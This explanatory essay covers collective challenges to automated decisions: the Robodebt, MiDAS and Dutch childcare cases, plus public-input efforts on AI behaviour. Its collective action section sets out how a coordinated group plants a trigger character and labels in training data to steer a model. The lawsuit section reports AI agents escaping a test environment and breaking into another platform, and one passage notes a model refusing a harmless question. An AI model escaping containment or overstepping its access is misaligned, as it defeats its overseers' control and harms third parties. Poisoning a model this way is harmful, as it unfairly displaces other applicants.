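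Appeals help least when a widely used model harms many people slightly. Suppose a chatbot tends to recommend loans that cost each of 10 million users $5 a year more than the best available offer. Together they lose $50 million a year, but the developer could receive no complaints, because each user loses so little. Even if someone did complain, one slightly expensive recommendation would not prove a fault. To find the problem, someone would have to compare a large sample of the chatbot's recommendations with the offers available at the time. The developer could then correct the model for future users, but those who had already signed would still have the more expensive loans.

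## Collective challenges to a whole system

When Ana proves that the missed payment isn't hers, the lender can correct her file and approve the loan. But unless it also fixes the software that put the payment there, the software may assign a stranger's late payment to another customer next month. Correcting the rule or process behind a decision helps everyone it covers, including people who never complained and people who haven't applied yet.

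The argument for challenging a system collectively has four premises:

1. Errors are correlated, because one fault produces the same mistake in many files.
2. Each person sees only her own case, so she can't tell a fault from an accident.
3. Each loss may be too small to be worth a dispute.
4. The decision maker can settle with the people who complain and keep the rule.

Suppose the payment-matching fault affects 10,000 customers, and each pays $200 more for credit elsewhere because of it. A dispute costs $300 in time and fees, so nearly everyone lets it go. A hundred people complain anyway, and the lender pays them $200 each. It has settled every complaint for $20,000 without fixing the fault. Together the customers have lost $2 million, so a joint case costing $500,000 would be worth bringing. If they win, the lender can search its database for all the affected files.

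The argument is weaker when a decision maker already uses appeals to find and fix faults in its system, because no lawsuit is needed to make it do so.

### When the errors have nothing in common

Now suppose that typing mistakes by the lender's clerks cause 10,000 wrongful refusals. One applicant's income is missing a zero, and another applicant's file has somebody else's address. No single correction would fix all the files, so someone would have to open each one, which would take 5,000 hours at half an hour per file. The first premise fails, and a court would have trouble deciding in a single lawsuit who should have received a loan.

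The applicants could still make a joint demand. If the lender showed applicants their records before deciding, as Huang and Grote propose, many would catch the mistakes, whatever the cause. So a collective challenge needs a remedy that works for the whole group, which most often comes from a shared cause but doesn't have to. Such a remedy mainly helps future applicants. People the lender has already refused would still have to prove their losses one by one.

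### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process called Robodebt to reclaim welfare benefits. It spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights in a period and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight. Anyone whose average was higher had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the government declared a debt, which it could deduct from later benefits or take from a tax refund or bank account.

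Suppose a student has no job for 13 fortnights, reports this correctly and receives benefits. She then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, which makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight she received benefits. The computer calculated the average by simple division, without machine learning, and officials chose to treat it as evidence of unreported income.

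According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The errors varied, and someone with a steady wage might have been overpaid. But all the cases shared the same legal defect, because average income alone never gave the government a legal basis for claiming a debt.

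Individual appeals against Robodebt often succeeded, but the scheme continued. The Federal Court of Australia's later judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), records that the government kept it going despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging and despite legal advice that the practice was unlawful. Each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt and did not bind the department in other cases. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued over her debt with help from Victoria Legal Aid, but the government reduced it to zero before the court could rule on the method.

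The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019. That month it also conceded a second test case, and the law firm Gordon Legal started a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in their position. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the government's decision, since the class action had only just begun.

The class action mattered more for compensation. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds, less than A$300 for each person who received a share. The judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The claimants could then add a claim for misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or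 reckless abuse of official power. In June 2026 the court set aside the first settlement and approved a further A$475 million.

About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the robodebt settlement, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

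### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to find fraud in unemployment claims. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeal over MiDAS, the plaintiffs described a method much like Robodebt's. MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so people who had worked for only part of it seemed to be hiding income. It then sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS applied fixed rules, and the errors the plaintiffs described did not depend on a model learning from data.

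Michigan acknowledged a 93% error rate for fraud findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By then the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still checking. Some of the claims dated from 2007, because the state had also run MiDAS on six years of old records.

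In Michigan, appeals failed at an earlier stage than in Australia. People who never saw the questionnaire or the finding could not appeal in time, and some learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their pay or tax refund. The automatic findings ended in August 2015, a few months after claimants and the United Auto Workers union filed a federal suit. A lawyer in that case expected the eventual settlement to reverse more than 35,000 findings.

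Compensation took longer and reached fewer people. Claimants brought a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. The class had about 3,000 people, who would get back more than the state had wrongly taken (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency had at first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The state's Supreme Court had ruled that the time limit for claims began when the state took the money, so a person with an excellent claim could lose it by finding out too late. The judge praised the lawyers for recovering everything for those they could represent under the court's limits.

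### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, or if a document lacked a signature, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who was €500 short could owe €15,000. When the authority suspected a childcare agency of fraud, it also sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used that agency.

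From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model, trained on past cases, to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. For some years the inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for discrimination and noted that the officials received no explanation of the scores. But the model only chose whom to check. The ruinous demands came from a rule that people had written and applied, so a perfectly fair model would have distributed the demands more evenly but left them just as ruinous.

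Even parents who did everything right on appeal lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families at one agency, and journalists, lawyers and members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. It blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the government, which resigned a month later.

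The state promised each victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

Better explanations would have helped little in these cases. Australians could win their own cases without changing anything for others, many people in Michigan found out too late, and Dutch parents faced a court that agreed with the rule. All three governments also made people disprove a debt or an accusation, which is harder than pointing to an error in a refusal.

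### Changing what a model learns

People whose data is used to train a model can try to change the model without the decision maker's consent. In algorithmic collective action, a group coordinates the data its members supply so that the trained model learns an association the group has chosen. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large the group must be for this to work.

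Suppose freelancers on a job platform want its model to label them as web developers. They put an unusual character in their résumés, and they also manage to have those résumés labelled "web developer" in the training data. The character is their signal. Success is the share of all résumés that the trained model would label "web developer" if they contained the signal. For a model that always predicts the most likely label given its training data, the guarantee is

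success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal. Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over "web developer" on such résumés. With Δ at 0.5, the guaranteed success is:

| Group's share of the data | Signal in 0.1% of ordinary résumés | Signal in 1% of ordinary résumés |
|---|---|---|
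| 0.1% | 50% | none |
| 1% | 95% | 50% |
| 5% | 99% | 90% |

A small group can succeed because only résumés that contain the character affect what the model learns about it. If almost nobody else uses the character, the group supplies nearly all of those résumés. One person usually can't do this on a large platform.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 30,000 real résumés, inserting a small dash every 20 words. When the group could change both text and labels, it reliably controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. But changing labels is often impossible. When members could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, equal to 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the target label among its predictions but did not consistently rank it first.

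A group can also try to make a model ignore a feature, such as the length of a video or a sensitive personal trait, which is closer to what most people want from a collective challenge. Members must relabel their data as if the feature were absent, so they first need to pool enough data to estimate what those labels would be.

### How easily a group fails

People don't follow instructions perfectly. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group twice as large in which 40% did. An organiser may therefore gain more from giving clear instructions than from recruiting more members.

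Groups acting on the same model can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success fell from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group also acted. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive guarantees that each group can calculate when it knows only part of what the others are doing, as is usual outside a laboratory.

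Protecting privacy can also make collective action harder. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise, so that nobody can learn much about an individual from the result. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found on four datasets that groups needed more members to be equally successful when privacy was stronger. They found no evidence that companies use privacy to block such groups, and a company that tried would make its model less accurate.

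All this depends on the company retraining its model on the group's data. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, point out that users rarely control whether this happens, and that a company can train on data from before the campaign. Some groups avoid the problem by acting on a system already in use. In the #DeclineNow campaign, drivers for the US delivery company DoorDash collectively rejected low-paying orders so that the system would offer higher pay.

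The method is also of little use to many people in this position. A lender trains its model on loans it has made, so the people it refused, who have the most reason to change the model, have no repayment data to contribute. Robodebt didn't learn from data at all, so people could not have changed its use of income averaging by coordinating how they reported their income.

Then there is the temptation to let others do the work. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs c, that members get the full benefit S, and that everyone else gets a fraction γ of it. Joining is worthwhile only if

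S > c/(1 − γ)

If outsiders get half the benefit and joining costs 0.2, the group must reach a success level of 0.4 before anyone has a selfish reason to join. Someone has to pay for the early stages, which is also why the Robodebt case needed a law firm that would charge only if it won. The judge doubted that anyone could have brought the case otherwise.

### When a group passes the cost on

An organised group may win at the expense of people who are not organised. If freelancers teach a model to favour a dash they plant as a signal, and a client interviews five people, each member who gets an interview takes the place of someone who has never heard of the dash and may be the better programmer. Planting a signal can be gaming on a larger scale, since the dash makes nobody more skilled.

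Hardt and colleagues reply that their approach is not adversarial, because people may legitimately pursue their own interests through the data they share. This is a fair answer to a platform that complains about its profits, but it doesn't address the harm to the programmer who lost the interview.

How much others lose from collective action depends on how the loss is spread. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) simulated music fans who add a chosen song to their playlists so that a streaming service recommends it more often. Recommendations of the chosen song changed far more than those of any other song, and the fans' own recommendations stayed as relevant as before. The result might be quite different if two candidates were competing for one job. Individuals who follow a lender's advice can also shift costs to others, so *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic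 Recourse* (2023) proposes taking those costs into account when searching for recourse.

Group lawsuits can help some members while leaving others worse off. The 2021 Robodebt settlement covered about 648,000 people, of whom about 202,000 received nothing and lost the right to sue over the same matters. The judge considered their claims weak and the arrangement fair because the government had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements rather than averaged income. In 2026, the company that funded the litigation received A$35 million out of the compensation.

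A useful test of a collective challenge is whether it also helps outsiders with the same grievance. Ending income averaging helped every welfare recipient with irregular earnings, including those who hadn't joined the class action. People can make a demand like this in public and defend it to those who pay for it. A secret mark in a résumé helps only the applicants who know about it, and such a tactic usually works only while few others know.

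### Who can bring the challenge

Groups can use four channels, which have very different powers. The details vary by country, so the table gives only the usual position.

| Channel | Who can start it | Records it can get | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | The union, for workers it represents | What the employer discloses in bargaining | An agreement on how the system treats workers |
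| Consumer or rights group | The group, if the law lets it act for others | Files that members request and pool | A complaint, a settlement or a lawsuit |
| Regulator | The regulator, on its own initiative or after a complaint | What it orders the organisation to hand over | Fines and orders to change or stop |
| Court | People who were harmed, or someone allowed to represent them | What the judge orders the parties to disclose | A ruling that a practice is unlawful, an order to stop, compensation |

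Unions can act before anyone has suffered a provable loss, and they can threaten to strike. But they depend on the employer for information. Solanki and colleagues cite research showing that employers can use privacy law to withhold workplace data from worker representatives during bargaining. Unions could ask for totals that reveal little about any individual, such as how many workers a system suspended and how often a reviewer reversed a suspension.

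Consumer and rights groups can fill the gap left by the second premise because they can compare many people's cases. What else they can do depends on the law. EU law lets approved bodies sue on behalf of consumers, and a French rights group's complaint led to the Uber fine. In the United States, many contracts require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. Courts generally enforce this, so a lender with such a clause can keep many of its borrowers from suing as a group.

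Regulators are best placed to get the records, but the people harmed rarely receive any of the money from a fine. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of applicants' nationality. That money went from one part of the state to another, and the parents' compensation came from elsewhere. Courts can award compensation, but only to people who meet their deadlines, which was a problem for claimants in Michigan.

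The Australian challenge required both a court and a Royal Commission. The court could order payment, but in 2021 it lacked the evidence. The Royal Commission could compel evidence but could only make recommendations. A group planning a challenge should therefore find out early which body can obtain the records, even if that body can't order payment.

These challenges all come after the harm, but Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui's *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* discusses proposals to let affected people and outside groups dispute a system's assumptions while developers are still designing it. Robodebt would have been easy to dispute at that stage. As an expert witness to the Royal Commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, students rarely earn the same amount all year, and the tax year doesn't match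 the academic year. A welfare adviser could have pointed this out from a one-page description of the method. The Dutch risk model would have been harder to judge from a description, and outsiders would have needed its inputs and test results, broken down by group, before any parent received a letter.

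## What the affected public can steer

Steering a system means changing what it does to people in future. An agency that consults people asks for their opinions but stays free to ignore them. If a welfare adviser points out a flaw in a planned system and the agency goes ahead anyway, it has consulted her, but she has not steered the system.

One way to tell whether participants had influence, and were not just heard, is to ask whether the system would have turned out differently if they had said the opposite. Influence is weaker than control, because an agency may follow the public's advice for years and then drop it when it becomes expensive. People have control when the agency must act on their answer even if it would rather not, as after a binding vote or a court order.

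A consultation can also stall before its public hearing takes place. The Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed rules that would require employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. In June 2026 it postponed the public hearing to work with other state agencies and announced no new date, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration*.

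### The levers, from near to far

The public could try to change at least seven things about a system like the one Ana's lender uses. The table starts with those closest to a single decision.

| Lever | Example | Who controls it | What a lay person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts on file | How the lender matches payments to customers | Lender and credit agency | What her own record should say |
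| Features allowed | Whether missed payments count | Lender, within the law | What each feature is and whom it hurts |
| Threshold | The passing score of 10 | Lender | Who would get loans, how many would default and who would pay |
| Objective | The most profit, or the most loans without a loss | Lender's managers and owners | What the lender counts as success |
| Permitted uses | Whether landlords may buy the score | Developer and legislature | Where else people use the score, and for what |
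| Deployment | Whether to score applicants at all | Lender, or the government for a public agency | Whether the system does better than what it replaces |
| Training of a general model | How a chatbot that screens applicants behaves | Developer | How she wants it to behave, and whether it does |

Challenging the facts on file takes the least expertise, because Ana knows whether she paid on time. But changing how the lender or the credit agency checks everyone's records usually takes someone with power over the company, such as the CFPB, which got Equifax to agree to a binding order.

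Americans changed which features lenders may use by getting Congress to ban credit discrimination by sex and marital status in 1974 and by race, religion and several other traits in 1976. People could take part in that debate without knowing statistics, because a feature can predict repayment well and still be one that lenders shouldn't use. After the vote, however, someone with technical skill has to check whether another feature, such as a postcode, serves as a proxy for a banned one.

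A system's objective is just as easy to understand but much harder for the public to influence. A lender that wants the most profit will treat the same applicants differently from one that wants to make as many loans as it can without a loss. Outsiders rarely get a say in which objective is chosen. Even if the DoorDash drivers who declined low-paying orders got better offers, the company would still decide its system's objective.

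Developers and their customers usually decide between them how an AI model may be used. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to give the US Department of War access it had requested. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Secretary of Defense moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The dispute was over what the military could do with a model, and the people those uses might affect had no part in it.

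It took Australians four years to stop Robodebt's income averaging. People who want to object earlier need to know what an agency is planning, and they may have to sue to find out, as EFF has done over an AI experiment in Medicare. EFF argues that systems behind consequential government decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable, and that many of the most popular AI designs are not.

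### What it would cost to approve Ana

The threshold is probably the best lever for a public debate, because people can judge its effects without understanding the model. Suppose 500 people pass at the current threshold of 10. A repaid loan earns the lender $500, and a default costs it $4,000. The lender estimates what would happen if it lowered the threshold:

| New threshold | Extra people approved | Repay | Default | Cost to the lender | Cost per existing borrower |
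|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 35 | 5 | $2,500 | $5 |
| 8 | 80 | 68 | 12 | $14,000 | $28 |
| 7 | 120 | 98 | 22 | $39,000 | $78 |

Ana scores 7, so she gets her loan only in the last row. Anyone can argue about these numbers without knowing that the lender deducts four points for a missed payment. One person may think $78 each is a fair price for 98 people getting loans they will repay. Another may worry about the 22 who will default and damage their own credit records. A third may choose a cutoff of 8, which gives loans to most of the people who would repay but leaves Ana out. The lender's statisticians have no special authority to decide who is right.

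They do supply the estimates, which are shaky here because the lender has no repayment records for people who score below 10. If it predicted 40 defaults among the 120 instead of 22, the cost would appear to be $240 per existing borrower, and many people who could accept $78 would reject $240. Before any debate, the lender should approve a random sample of people who score between 7 and 10, wait to see who repays, and publish the results.

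The outcome also depends on whom the lender asks. If the 500 existing borrowers and the 120 who would gain all voted in their own interest, the threshold would stay at 10. A random sample of the town's residents might decide otherwise, since most of them would neither pay nor borrow. A private lender can respond to an unprofitable threshold by making fewer loans, so a town that wants a threshold of 7 may have to cover the $39,000 itself, for instance by guaranteeing the extra loans.

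Thresholds of this kind exist in public life, and they can be very hard to change. Dutch courts, for example, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefit until 2019.

### Asking the public how a model should behave

Developers who want public input on a general language model have asked people how it should behave, because it has no passing score to vote on.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the most fully documented attempt to give the public a say in how an AI model is trained. In 2023, Anthropic was training its models with a constitution, a written list of principles for choosing the better of two possible responses. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, asked the public for one.

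The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic data. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, after an earlier trial without this filter produced poor data. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after at least 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

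The researchers then turned this into a usable list by removing duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that a constitution could not deliver, such as having the AI report illegal activity, even if those were what a participant cared about most.

To choose among the rest, the researchers divided participants into two groups by how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

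consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The consensus score protects the smaller group. Suppose group A contains four fifths of the participants and group B the rest. If 98% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, about 90% of all participants agree with it, but its consensus score is only 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with has less support overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the researchers would have dropped the more popular statement and kept the other.

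That cut-off came from Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the public's top 95. They wanted the two lists to be comparable and the training to work, and they acknowledge there was no "true" number. Still, the public would have got more of its ideas in if Anthropic's constitution had contained more.

The two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts. The public's version emphasised impartiality and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in language and maths. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other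 model refused to answer.

The participants influenced the model, because different votes would have produced a different one. But the model was an experiment, and Anthropic still decided what to release. In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle drawn from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Even full adoption would have left much undecided. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Most hard cases involve such conflicts. For example, someone who votes for an AI to be as helpful as possible and also to avoid harm has not said what it should do when a helpful answer is dangerous.

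OpenAI used a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts on which people's values differ. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 of them, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not review the Model Spec, OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave.

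To compare people's views with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to it. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement does not mean that 80% of people approve of the Spec. OpenAI notes that the text leaves room for interpretation and that the model applying it had learned from data on human preferences. The model may therefore have filled gaps in the text with what people tend to like, which would raise the agreement regardless of the Spec's content.

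OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and some by software, and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest. Changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. Some caution was reasonable, because a person ranking replies to one political question has no reason to consider what happens if a model persuades millions of voters. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant, so a misreading could have gone uncorrected. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

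### Forums and citizens' assemblies

Other exercises give people more time to talk but connect them less closely to any particular system. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms. The lab compared their views with those of control groups, according to its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. This exercise is the closest to Ana's problem because it dealt with algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, and not with chatbots. But legislators had already postponed the law.

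A month later, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The Collective Intelligence Project also joined the forum and ran a related round of the Global Dialogues, its international surveys. In *Democracy and AI*, it reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used results from these surveys, and that it planned to make the surveys permanent in 2026.

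People consulted about AI do not always favour more public control. In the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random to reflect the population, who study an issue and recommend policies. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a survey of 734 people and 20 proposals from 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who met in November 2025. A university organised the assembly, so its proposals are not binding. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended in June 2026 that the government set up an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement by one of the governing parties. The University of Edinburgh's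 *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar recommendation for a permanent assembly in the United Kingdom.

Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a change in the constitution. The assembly could only recommend the change, but voters approved it in a binding referendum in 2018. An assembly on AI would need a similar next step, such as a promise that parliament will vote on its proposals by a certain date.

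### Does taking part only make decisions look legitimate?

A common objection to these exercises is that participation without power lends legitimacy to decisions others have already made. The forum on AI agents is open to this objection because its guiding questions did not include whether companies should release agents at all. The Collective Intelligence Project more or less concedes the point in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, writing that while people debate how much autonomy agents should have, "deployment is happening right now".

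Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people that those with power over them use it rightfully. This definition strengthens the objection, because a company could gain legitimacy by making people feel heard, even if it changed nothing. Those people may then see less need for a law.

The limit Abiri sees in company appeals, such as those to Meta's court-like Oversight Board, also applies to a language model's constitution. Finding a fairer way to choose the principles doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI should be choosing them for everyone.

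Defenders of these consultations can reply that a developer has to train its model on some set of principles. If no legislature has written them, the realistic alternative to consulting 1,000 people is to let a few employees decide alone. In 2023, the public's version also did better on the bias test. The data from both companies' exercises is public, so a journalist or legislator can look for requests that the developer ignored.

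This is a good answer to the claim that consultation is worthless, but not to the worry that it will replace stronger controls. Whether it does depends on what else happens. A developer could do a lot to address that worry with little effort by saying in advance which decisions are open, letting participants answer that it shouldn't release the product, giving a reason for each proposal it rejects, and checking with participants that it has understood them. If a developer refuses to commit to any of this before it hears the answers, participants should assume that it only wants their opinions.

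### Votes on data centres

Voters have had much more power over where companies build data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, 2026, local ballots in ten US states included 41 measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres on all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Granville, Urbana and several other Ohio towns approved outright bans, while Sunbury and others banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory, so officials don't have to follow the results.

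The votes may lead to wider restrictions. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states with such measures and reports that the incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine, who take office in January 2027, have all called for a pause in construction. Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission after a campaign partly about data centres' effect on electricity bills. Political groups with funding from the AI industry spent millions on the elections but achieved little.

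None of this changes the decisions anyone gets from a model. The voters were mostly worried about electricity, water, noise and land, and a developer that loses a site in Ohio can build the same data centre elsewhere and run the same model in it. If enough places refused, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow the development of large models, useful and harmful alike. Ana's lender would not be affected, because a formula with three features runs on any laptop.

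### A lawsuit to stop development

Nine days after the vote, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a California court to halt development of frontier AI, the most capable models. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

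The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek a court order against unlawful business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. As evidence, it cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company's platform. It also quotes the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

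The plaintiffs say the companies have endangered public health and interfered with other people's use of their computers. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with these dangers, which matters because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

A chief executive's warning shows that the company knew of a risk, not that it broke a law. The documented intrusions into other people's computers are better evidence of lawbreaking. But a judge who finds those intrusions unlawful could order better containment instead of a halt, and the companies will presumably argue that Congress should decide whether to stop a whole industry. That argument has some merit, because nobody elected the four nonprofits, and the millions of people who use these models have no say in what the plaintiffs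 ask for or settle for. The same is true of the companies, however, and Congress has so far not regulated them.

Even a complete victory would do little for someone an existing system has rejected. The order the plaintiffs want concerns new models, so an employer could keep rejecting applicants with the model it already has.
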